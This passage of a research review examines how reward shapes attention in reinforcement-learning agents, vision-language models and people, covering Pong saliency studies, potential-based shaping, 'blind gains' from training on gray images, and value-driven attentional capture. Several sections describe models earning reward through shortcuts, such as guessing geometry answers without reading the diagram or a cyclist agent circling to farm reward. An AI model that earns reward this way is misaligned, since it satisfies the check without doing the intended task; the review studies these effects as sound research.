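A study with simpler games has much better numbers. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) built three versions of Pong, the video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In all three, the agent gains a point when the main ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the agent. The baseline version has only this ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that is worth no points. In the dual version, the agent also gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses.

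These networks have no attention layer, so the researchers used saliency maps. Their main method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, starts from the network's output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. The researchers then added up the shares for each ball, paddle and score display. They used the same 50 stored images throughout training, so an agent's play could not change the images it was measured on.

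After training, agents in the distractor version gave more attention to the main ball, and agents in the dual version gave more to the second ball. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents per version and compared attention profiles between the two versions that had two balls. Their measure of separation, R, is 0 if profiles from different versions are as alike as profiles from the same version, and 1 if the two groups are completely separate. R was 0.97, so variation between networks can't explain the difference.

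The preference for the second ball in the dual version also makes sense, because hitting that ball earns a reward immediately. Hitting the main ball earns one only if the ball gets past an opponent that the program always keeps level with it.

Besides the reward, the two versions differed in how the second ball moves. It bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version but passes through it in the dual version. The balls look the same in both, but the difference in movement could affect how much an agent needs to watch the second one. This seems unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

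Beylier and colleagues tested whether attention matched behaviour by giving 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. The researchers add that swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences, and conclude that the agents had learned which ball mattered and were not just reacting to its colour. But for the swap they describe in detail, they retrained 20 agents per version with the colours exchanged and measured the agents' attention, not their choices.

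Colour probably did little to help the agents tell the balls apart, because the game's preprocessing turns every image grey before the agent sees it. Under the usual conversion, the white ball has a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226. The agents probably relied on another cue, possibly the opponent's paddle, which follows the main ball.

In the distractor version, agents still gave some attention to the unrewarded ball and sometimes went for it in the choice test. Beylier and colleagues treat this as misallocated attention and an unintended strategy. The second ball had never earned anything, so an earlier reward can't explain the behavior. A simpler explanation is that nothing in training discouraged it, since an agent loses no reward by chasing the second ball while the main ball is far away. The two balls also look almost the same, so an agent has to process both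 to know which one to follow, and some attention to the unrewarded ball may be useful.

### How attention changes during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already followed attention over the course of training in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained agents with PPO on six Atari games, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time, and measured how much the activity late in the network changed. They compared the resulting maps with the predictions of a model trained on expert human players' eye movements.

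The correlation between the agents' maps and human attention rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 by the end. Early maps were closer to a model of purely visual features, such as colour and brightness, while later ones gave more weight to objects connected with reward. Scores rose as the maps became more human-like, with an average correlation of 0.81. This correlation doesn't show that more human-like attention caused better play, because almost anything that improves with training would correlate with the score.

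Guo and colleagues also changed what the agents were trained to maximise, while keeping the games' points the same, by varying the discount factor γ, which sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, agents with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. Agents with γ = 0.9999 attended to the display of remaining lives, which matters only much later in the game, and agents with γ = 0.99 attended to both. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with γ = 0.9 focused on an approaching enemy, while those with higher values also attended to the oxygen gauge. The agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher than those with the default of 0.99.

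This is good evidence that the objective affects attention, because the researchers trained five networks per setting and tested them all on the same images. Under the default settings, maps from networks with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.92, so a single network in the driving study may be more representative than expected. But Guo and colleagues used different networks, playing different games, and did not measure attention weights.

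Attention in the Pong agents also developed in a regular order, going first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle, at about the time that play improved. In another of Beylier and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm had to reach for a joystick and use it to park a toy car. Early on, most of the reward came from moving the arm closer to the joystick, and attention to the arm's position and movement rose. Vision became more important later, when more of the reward came from parking. These agents all had the same reward function, so the shift shows that attention followed whichever part of the reward the agent was currently learning to earn.

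### Guidance that leaves the task unchanged

The complete driving reward adds terms to the basic one. These terms look like reward shaping because they give the agent feedback long before it crashes. But an extra reward can guide an agent toward the original task or give it a different one. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a well-known case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it earned reward while riding toward the goal and lost none on the way back.

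*Potential-based shaping* prevents this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a situation with higher potential, and pays when it goes back. Over a whole run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because the potential of every situation in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s_0) remains. In a task that never ends, the final term fades away as long as the potential is bounded. Every policy that starts in the same place therefore gets the same total from shaping, and riding in circles gains nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping of this form never changes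 which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other form of added reward can change them, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

The guarantee doesn't cover what a network represents. Shaping changes the value of each action to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any one situation, this subtracts the same amount from every action's value, so the best action doesn't change. But a network that estimates these values now has to produce different numbers, and this can change which situations it needs to tell apart.

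In a simple example, an agent walks down a long corridor to a door, losing one point per step, with no discounting. The value of walking toward the door is −10 from ten steps away and −1 from one step away, so a network that estimates these values has to encode distance. If the designer sets the potential to the best achievable value, which is minus the distance, a step toward the door earns −1 + 1 = 0 and a step away earns −1 − 1 = −2. These are also the values of the two actions everywhere except at the closed end of the corridor, so the network no longer needs to encode distance to get them right. The best policy is still to walk to the door.

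Shaping can also do the opposite. Suppose the orchard robot has no use for the gate to the next field, but the designer gives a higher potential to situations where the gate is open. The robot's best policy stays the same, because the shaping rewards cancel out. But a network that estimates action values now has to encode whether the gate is open, because the values depend on it, while a network that only chooses actions does not. The same difference in outputs probably made DQN and PPO represent a maze differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the shift by Φ(s) also applies to "soft" action values, the kind used by the algorithm that trained the driving agents.

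Shaping can affect learning even where it doesn't change the final policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent that uses the potential function Φ as its initial value estimates. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this result applies to agents that store values in a table and doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks.

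Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but a network uses the same weights for many situations, so what it learns early may affect what it encodes later. Learning can depend on details that the guarantee ignores. For example, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential changes how well shaping works, including in agents with neural networks, even though it doesn't change which situations the potential favours.

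### Separating guidance from a new task

The rewards in the driving and Pong experiments don't have the potential-based form. In the driving study, the car receives a progress bonus of 0.2 for every time step in which it gets further along its route, however small the distance, and it loses none of that bonus if it reverses. A car that covers the same route in twice as many steps receives twice the bonus. The near-collision penalty depends on how long the car stays close to another vehicle. At a time to collision of 0.75 seconds, the penalty is 0.1 points per step. There are ten steps in a second, so one second at that time to collision carries the same penalty as a crash. An agent with this penalty has good reason to drive differently from one without it.

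In Pong, the dual version rewards the agent for hitting a second ball, which earns nothing in the distractor version. An agent that ignored the main ball and returned only the second one could do well in the dual version and badly in the distractor version. Both experiments therefore changed the task as well as the guidance. They are evidence that agents with different tasks attend to different things, but they don't show that guidance toward the same goal would change attention.

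A suitable experiment could use the driving agents with three rewards:

- the minimal reward alone
- the minimal reward plus the near-collision penalty in its present form
- the minimal reward plus a potential-based version, with Φ(s) = −0.2 · max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

The potential-based version subtracts reward as the car gets dangerously close to another vehicle and gives it back as the car moves away. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison for walking robots, using each term once as a direct reward and once as a potential. For the driving experiment, the potential would have to be zero at the end of every drive. The researchers would train many networks with each reward and run them all on the same recorded scenes.

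If only the direct penalty raised attention to other vehicles, the change of task would be the likely cause. If the potential-based version also raised it, even among agents that had learned to drive the same way as those with the minimal reward, then guidance alone would have affected attention. The researchers should compare networks that have learned to drive equally well, since shaping may simply speed up training. They should also examine the parts of the network that choose actions separately from the parts that estimate value. The value estimates would have to reflect the potential, which here depends on other vehicles, so the parts that produce them might pay more attention to vehicles without any effect on driving.

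### Whether attention shows what drives behaviour

All of these results depend on measures that may not reflect what an agent uses. Benabdelouahad and colleagues summarise the dispute about attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often did not correlate with another measure of importance, how much small changes in the input affect the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights can be informative if researchers validate them properly. Benabdelouahad and colleagues avoid the dispute by claiming only that reward affects how attention is distributed, not that attention explains what the car does. This claim is reasonable but narrower than their title, which suggests the paper shows what driving agents "see".

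Saliency maps have a similar problem. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They also tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at gaps in the bricks. Agents often open a gap and send the ball through it, and saliency maps can highlight the area around it. But when the researchers mirrored the bricks so that the gap was on the other side, the highlighted pattern did not move with it, so the map was apparently not highlighting gaps in general.

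Beylier and colleagues ran a better-supported test in the same game, training agents with four algorithms on the same reward. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while those trained with PPO and A2C gave about 20%. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents scored lower, in the worst case losing nearly all of their score, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the score display and a wall, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect on any of them.

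This shows that some agents' play depended on the colour of the bricks, and that the saliency maps had correctly indicated which agents these were. The new colour alone can't explain why only two of the four groups failed, because it was equally unfamiliar to all of them. The result doesn't show that reward caused the dependence, because all four groups had the same reward. Part of the cause seems to be the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. With larger stores, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores coped better with the new colour.

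The choice test in Pong is weaker evidence about the maps. It confirms that agents prefer the ball that ranks higher on the map, but an agent rewarded for hitting the second ball would probably chase it whatever the map showed. A stronger test would move or hide one ball, change nothing else, and measure how much the agent's next action changes.

The driving study has no such test, but one would be easy to design. Researchers could shift the planned route slightly to one side in recorded scenes and measure how much each agent's steering changes. If the minimal agent's steering changes much more than the complete agent's, its greater attention to the route (33.5% versus 16.4%) reflects a greater influence on its driving. If both change equally, the gap in attention reflects only how the first layer divides its input.

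## When a model can earn reward without looking at the image

The usual reward for a vision-language model depends only on its answer, which the model can often work out or guess from the text. Researchers can test whether the image matters by removing it, either during training or when they test the model. Both experiments are worth running, and they measure different things.

### Every right answer earns the same reward

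The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. The model receives an image and a question and samples several answers, each with written reasoning. A common scoring rule gives half a point for a correct answer and half a point for the required format. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

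A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all the answers to the same question. Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model gives five well-formatted answers about an angle in a diagram, and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so A is about +1.2 for the correct answers and −0.8 for the others. One correct answer may come from reading the diagram and the other from guessing that such angles are usually 60°, but training strengthens both equally. Training also doesn't discourage guessing when the model can't read the diagram, because a wrong guess scores no worse than "I can't tell". If guessing gives the correct answer more often than reading the diagram does, training will favour guessing.

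Wu, Lin and colleagues measured how closely this kind of reward correlates with correct perception in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026). Their models solved Sudoku and graph-colouring puzzles from images and had to write down what they saw before reasoning about it. The reward's correlation with correct reasoning was 0.65 to 1.00, but its correlation with correct perception was only 0.34 to 0.43. Training improved reasoning more than perception in all four combinations of model and puzzle. An extra reward for describing the puzzle correctly raised final accuracy by up to 6 points.

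### What models learn from gray images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested how much a model would improve if it saw no images during this training. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights (3B) in the version they used, for 100 steps on geometry problems. Each copy received either the real diagrams, written captions, no images, or a plain gray canvas. The original model answered 17.5% of 601 new problems correctly. The table shows the gains over the original model under the same test condition, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

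| Seen in training | Tested with real images | Tested with gray canvases | Tested with no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| Captions | +17.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| No images | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Gray canvases | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

Training on gray canvases produced about half as much gain as training on real images. With the 7B version of the model, it produced 78% as much, but that figure comes from one run per condition and could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 92%.

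Ye and colleagues call these improvements *blind gains*. The gains nearly vanish when the test images are missing, so the models do use images at test time. But a model trained only on gray canvases can't have learned its improvement from images. It may, for example, have become better at setting up equations, and then taken the numbers from the diagrams at test time. Gray training also produced 51% of the real-image gain on the 497 questions where the scoring program could already extract an answer from the original model's output, though this doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from better formatting.

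Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found that training on black images improved scores in physics and mathematics. They traced these gains mainly to the text of the questions. One model still gained 26.6 points on a mathematics benchmark when a quarter of the training text was deleted, but almost nothing when all of it was deleted.

Xiang and colleagues also tested models on physics problems in four versions, which moved information step by step from the text into the image. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 9.9% of the text-only problems and 6.4% of the all-image ones. These figures rose to 18.3% and 10.8% after training on real images, and to 20.9% and 13.0% after training on black images. They stress that the gap between the two versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 with real images and 7.9 with black ones, but accuracy also roughly doubled on both versions.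 All-image accuracy was 65% of text-only accuracy before training, 59% after training on real images, and 62% after training on black images. This looks more like the model failed to improve at using images than like it lost much of that ability.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, go further and call such models "blind reasoners". They report that removing the images barely hurt one trained model and improved another's accuracy by 3.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' results on the same benchmark. Ye and colleagues' original 7B model scored 68% with images and 37% without, and a copy trained mostly on ordinary visual questions scored 70% and 37%.

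### One question about two scenes

A benchmark score doesn't show which visual skill has changed. To find out, Ye and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in one fact and asked the same question about both. In one pair, the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest of eight labelled points. In the first image, that point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the second, K8 is still the lowest point but has moved to (6, −1), so the answer is 6. The model solves the pair only if it gets both answers right.

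A model that ignores the image has the same input both times. If it always gives its most probable answer, it gives the same answer twice, so at least one is wrong and it scores zero on every such pair. Ordinary scoring would give it half marks in this example for always answering −1. A model that samples its answers at random could still get both right by luck.

The researchers also varied how much help the question gives. The easiest version names K8 and marks it with an arrow, and a harder one only names it. The hardest, which they call *discovery*, describes the target only as the lowest point, so the model has to find it before reading its position.

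On a separate set of pairs, the 3B models trained on geometry problems improved at reading a marked value, by 14.3 points when trained with real images and 13.8 with gray ones. When they had to find a named point and read its coordinate, the models trained with real images gained only 1.8 points, which was equivalent to no gain under the researchers' test, and those trained with gray images lost 2.8. The models had mostly improved at reading values whose location was already marked, and seeing real images during training made almost no difference to that improvement.

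### Higher scores and worse grounding

Longer training made the model worse at finding named points. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real diagrams for 400 steps, in two runs. Accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy on the named-point pairs started at 45.5%, rose slightly by step 100, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%. The researchers call this *grounding corrosion*, where grounding means basing an answer on the right part of the image.

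The result is less alarming because a model whose training stopped at peak benchmark accuracy would have lost very little grounding. Benchmark accuracy peaked at step 200, at 48.3% and 49.6%, when named-point accuracy was still within a percentage point of its starting value. Both measures declined after that.

The cause is also unclear. Besides being longer, these runs updated the vision encoder, used unfiltered problems and added a format reward. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences. The larger model showed no such loss in its shorter run, where training on real images improved named-point accuracy by 3.5 points.

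The three models trained on gray canvases made many of the same errors. Each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the original model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. Within those shared pairs, all three models got the same 40 questions wrong and gave identical wrong answers to 39 of them. Fifteen of these identical answers were the right number with its sign flipped, usually 1 instead of −1.

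Answers to geometry problems are mostly lengths and angles, so training on them may have biased the models toward reporting positive numbers. Some of the apparent loss of grounding would then come from this bias rather than from a failure to find the point. Testing the models on plots with only positive coordinates would help separate the two.

### Whether other models lose grounding

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, found a similar loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose performance on a perception task fell by 7% when they rewarded only reasoning. Several published reasoning models also did worse on perception than the models they were built from. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which was trained with a wider mix of rewards, was an exception. When Phan and colleagues mixed general tasks, including perception, back into training, their model ended up slightly better at perception than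 it had started. This suggests that the loss comes from rewarding too narrow a set of skills and is avoidable.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a medical study, swapped the images between questions. A model trained by reinforcement learning with images changed its answer 39.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original model and 50.0% for one trained on text alone. This difference is evidence that training with images reduced reliance on them. The study's conclusion that the first model ignored the image in the other 60.2% of its answers is too strong, because two different scans can have the same correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

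Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to act in four visual environments, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a search for objects in simulated rooms. They then asked it simple questions about images from these environments, such as how many boxes there were. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by up to about 11 points, while training the model to imitate expert play did not improve it.

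To see where the change happened, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the answers from the network's internal activity. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the classifiers' accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% at the vision encoder's output but rose from 80.6% to 91.7% in a middle layer of the language model. The language model also gave slightly more attention to the image. Adding a fixed amount of attention to the image in the original model, without training, reproduced part of the gain, so the shift in attention probably contributed.

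More attention to the image doesn't always mean better vision, though. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* that reinforcement learning increased attention to images in three families of models, but vision did not improve steadily across the stages of training. They measured vision by counting the questions that a model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place.

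Differences between the tasks may explain why Zhang and colleagues' results differ from the others. A model can't reliably push boxes onto targets without seeing where they are, but the text of a geometry question may contain much of what the model needs to answer it. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on blank images, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing.

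### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by building a task that a model can't solve from the text. They trained the 7B model on scenes like the one with K8, using discovery questions and questions that ask only which point is lowest, leftmost and so on. The training scenes had 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new scenes with 20. As usual, half the reward was for correctness and half for format.

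Discovery accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. When tested on gray canvases, the trained models got none of the 200 questions right because they always answered 0, which was never a correct coordinate. The guarantee about pairs doesn't apply to this test, because the researchers scored each question separately.

Training on gray canvases produced almost none of the gain. After 30 steps, across four runs, models trained on real images scored 35.4 points higher than models trained on gray canvases, which ended slightly below the original model. In the geometry experiment, training on gray canvases had produced at least half of the gain.

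This comparison has a weakness, because the gray-trained models received almost no reward for correctness. If an answer has probability p of being correct, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

At the start of gray training, the probability p of a correct answer was at most about 0.005, so only about one group in forty had a correct answer for training to strengthen. By step 30, 2% to 5% of answers were correct, compared with at least 97% for models that saw real images. The gray-trained models might have failed to improve only because they had so little reward to learn from.

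Another control deals with this problem by keeping the real images and adding to each prompt a caption that often contained enough information to answer the question. Models trained this way also got at least 97% of their training answers right by step 30. But when tested with images alone, they gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions. They had seen the same images and earned as much reward as those models, so the difference comes from the captions, which gave them an easier way to earn it. This is the study's best evidence that what a model learns depends on what it must do to earn reward.

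The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so a given image reached the language model in the same form before and after training. The information needed to find the point was already there, and training improved how the model used it. In the bisimulation cases, by contrast, the representation itself can lose a distinction because no reward depends on it.

Researchers can also encourage models to use the image without building artificial scenes. Gao and colleagues changed the training objective so that a model's answers had to depend on whether parts of the image were hidden. This raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 65.4% to 69.7%. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on questions that require watching the video improved video understanding.

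### Costs and limits

After 30 steps of training only on coordinate scenes, the 7B model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions had fallen from 50.9% to 41.9%, mostly because it did worse on multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture with one-third coordinate scenes avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the discovery gain, though the researchers ran each mixture only once.

The new skill carried over to coordinate plots the researchers had made earlier for a different test, and accuracy on named-point pairs there rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On marked plots in another visual style, accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Ye and colleagues have not shown that the method works on photographs, where it is harder to establish that a question requires the image.

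Ye and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, and Xiang and colleagues' blind gains also come from Qwen models. Blind gains may be smaller in other families because, as Ye and colleagues note, earlier work found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random or wrong. Ye and colleagues also gave the paired test to models they had not trained from two other families, Gemma-3 and InternVL3, and both scored zero without images. The test therefore works for those models, but the study did not train them on gray canvases to see whether they would improve too.

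## Cues that keep their pull after the reward has moved

An agent can keep attending to a cue after the cue stops signalling reward. Psychologists have studied this most closely in people, using colours that once signalled money. They call it *value-driven attentional capture* when a former reward cue draws attention even though it is irrelevant to the current task.

### Colours that used to pay

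Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, trained 26 people to find a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of the participants, a correct answer paid 5 cents on 80% of trials with a red circle and 1 cent on the rest, and green had the opposite odds. The other half had the colours swapped. The circle's colour didn't affect which answer was correct, so neither answer paid more than the other.

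After 1,008 trials, the payments stopped and participants had to find the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles. The researchers told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but one of the other shapes was red or green on half of the trials.

People took 665 milliseconds on average to respond when nothing on the screen was red or green, 673 when one shape had the low-paying colour, and 681 when one had the high-paying colour. Error rates did not differ. The 16-millisecond delay with the high-paying colour is only about 2%, but it was fairly consistent across participants, with a mean roughly 0.7 times its standard deviation. The odd shape was the most conspicuous thing on the screen and the only thing participants were looking for, so neither conspicuousness nor the current goal explains the delay.

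In a shorter version with 24 new people, 240 training trials and doubled payments, the delay was 15 milliseconds. People were also 66 milliseconds slower when the target appeared where a high-paying colour had been on the previous trial, which suggests that they had attended to that location and then shifted their attention away. When 19 of these people came back 4 to 21 days later, the high-paying colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds, although they had already done 240 trials without payment.

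### Was it the money?

The participants had also spent all of training searching for red and green, and people might keep attending to things they used to look for, whether or not they had been rewarded for finding them. Anderson and colleagues checked this by giving ten people the same training for a flat fee. They found no delay afterwards, but an effect this small is easy to miss with ten people.

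In *Assessing the role of accuracy-based feedback in value-driven attentional capture*, Grubb and Li (2018) ran the unpaid version with 80 people, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. After only 240 training trials, the former target colours slowed search by 12.8 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 18.1), about as much as after paid training. Grubb and Li could not explain why a nearly identical experiment with 40 people had found no such delay. They suspected that displaying the word "correct" after right answers mattered, but doing so made no detectable difference.

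Comparing a formerly paid colour with no such colour therefore can't isolate the effect of reward. Comparing a high-paying colour with a low-paying one can, because participants had searched for both equally often. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) made this comparison with 18 people, using a distractor that was the only coloured shape on the screen. Responses took 655 milliseconds without the distractor, 710 when it had the low-paying colour and 728 when it had the high-paying one. Most of the delay came from the distractor being conspicuous, but the higher payment added 18 milliseconds, a standardised effect of 0.81.

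In later experiments, the rewarded colour was never a target. *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 153 people searched for a diamond while the colour of a distractor signalled whether the trial was worth ten times the usual points. Faster answers earned more, so people lost the most points by attending to the distractor on high-reward trials. The researchers occasionally asked one group to report the distractor's colour and the other to report its location. The high-reward colour slowed responses by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward colour in the colour group, but by only 1.2 milliseconds more in the location group. The evidence for a difference between the groups is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test). If the difference is real, pairing a colour with reward isn't enough to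 make it capture attention, and the person also has to attend to the colour while learning.

Garre-Frutos and colleagues compare their result with *Reward-Driven Distraction*, a meta-analysis by Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues. It estimated the average effect across many kinds of experiment at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.48, which is less than half of the 0.81 from 2011. Milner et al. (2023) failed to find the effect in three experiments and suggest that it depends on the task's demands. Reward does seem to draw some extra attention, but less than it appeared to in the early experiments, and some of what they measured was probably a habit of searching.

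### Knowing that the reward has changed

People can know that a colour no longer signals a large reward and still attend to it. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) separated the effect of this knowledge from the effect of experience. Their participants won a piece of fruit by looking quickly at a diamond. The colour of another shape signalled whether the fruit was a lemon or a banana, one worth 500 points and the other 10. Participants who looked at the coloured shape before the diamond lost the fruit.

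After training, the researchers told participants that both fruits were now worth 10 points or, in another version, 500. Participants kept looking more at the formerly high-value colour than at the other, even when the screen still showed them which fruit they had won. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped the two values. Knowing about the swap was not enough to redirect participants' attention, but their attention did shift once they could again see which fruit they were winning.

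People's attention seems to adjust to outcomes but not to announcements, although in the first two versions it didn't adjust to outcomes either. Le and colleagues suggest that updating attention takes effort, which people make only when one colour is still worth more than the other. If so, the old attention habit persists partly because people have no reason to change it.

Evidence on how long capture lasts is also mixed. In the experiment with a single coloured distractor, the extra delay for the high-reward colour shrank over 480 unrewarded trials. Milner et al. also saw capture fade without reward in the cases where they found it, but Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite one study in which it lasted more than a year. These findings are compatible if capture weakens through unrewarded experience and not through time alone, but the people who still showed the full delay after 240 unrewarded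 trials don't quite fit that explanation.

### How a cue acquires value

A cue that predicts reward comes to attract attention and be wanted, a quality called *incentive salience*. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologist Dalbir Bindra, who proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivating power of the reward it predicts.

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003), in *A Computational Substrate for Incentive Salience*, connected this idea to *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The method keeps a value V(s) for each situation s and corrects it with a prediction error δ whenever one situation leads to the next:

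δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward received on the way to the next situation s′, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The error is positive when the outcome is better than V(s) predicted. McClure and colleagues proposed that the brain chemical dopamine carries this error, and that the same signal updates the values and pushes the animal toward actions that lead to high value. On this account, a cue's incentive salience is the future reward the animal has learned to expect from it.

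Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, then a click sounds, and then a rat gets juice worth 1 point. All values start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The time before the light keeps a value of 0, because no earlier cue predicts the light.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the click | Error at the juice | Value of light afterwards | Value of click afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
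| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the juice is surprising. The click then gains value because juice follows it, and the light gains value because the click follows it. After many trials, the rat fully expects the juice, and the whole error occurs at the light, the earliest sign that juice is coming. If the juice stops, its absence produces an error of −1, and the values fall over the following trials.

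The account therefore predicts that a cue keeps its pull at first and loses it through unrewarded experience. It also predicts that announcing a change in reward has no effect by itself, which matches the results of the fruit experiments after the swap.

Massa, Crotty and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating the reliability of target-color information modulates value-driven attentional capture*, tested the claim that value moves to the earliest cue. They trained 79 people with four target colours. Before each search, two small squares appeared in the middle of the screen. The squares showed exactly which target was coming for two of the colours, but left it uncertain for the other two. If the claim is right, a target should have gained less pull on attention when the squares identified its colour, because the squares were then the earliest sign of the reward.

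The results only partly support the temporal-difference account. *Information Reliability Modulates Experience-Driven Attention* reports that colours the squares had reliably predicted later caused less delay and drew fewer first looks than the other colours. But it made no difference whether a colour had usually paid 10 cents or 2 cents, although the account predicts that it should. Perhaps people learned to attend to colours that had given them new information, regardless of how much the colours paid.

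### Salt that became attractive before anyone tasted it

Values of this kind change only when the animal has a new experience of the cue or of what follows it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats' response to a cue could change without such an experience. When one lever slid into the cage, the rats got a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they soon learned to back away from that lever. Another lever signalled sugar water, and they approached it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, a state these animals had never been in. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. No salt came with the lever in this test, so they could not have learned by tasting the salt that it was now good.

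If the lever's learned value was −1, temporal-difference learning leaves it at −1 until the rat tastes salt in its new state, and so predicts that the rat will back away from the lever.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already built a model for such cases, based on earlier evidence about salt appetite and drugs. In their model, the learned value stays as it is, and a factor κ (kappa) for the animal's bodily state modifies it when the animal meets the cue again. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, κ is above 1 if the animal is more deprived than it was in training and below 1 if it is less deprived. The model has two versions, one that multiplies and one that adds:

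r̃ = κ · r

r̃ = r + log κ

In these formulas, r is the learned value of the outcome and r̃ is its value in the current state. Multiplication works for hunger, which makes a good outcome better. It fails for salt because κ is never negative, so multiplying by it can't make a negative value positive. If r is −1 and κ rises to 10, multiplication gives −10, and the rat should flee faster than before. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, so the rat should approach.

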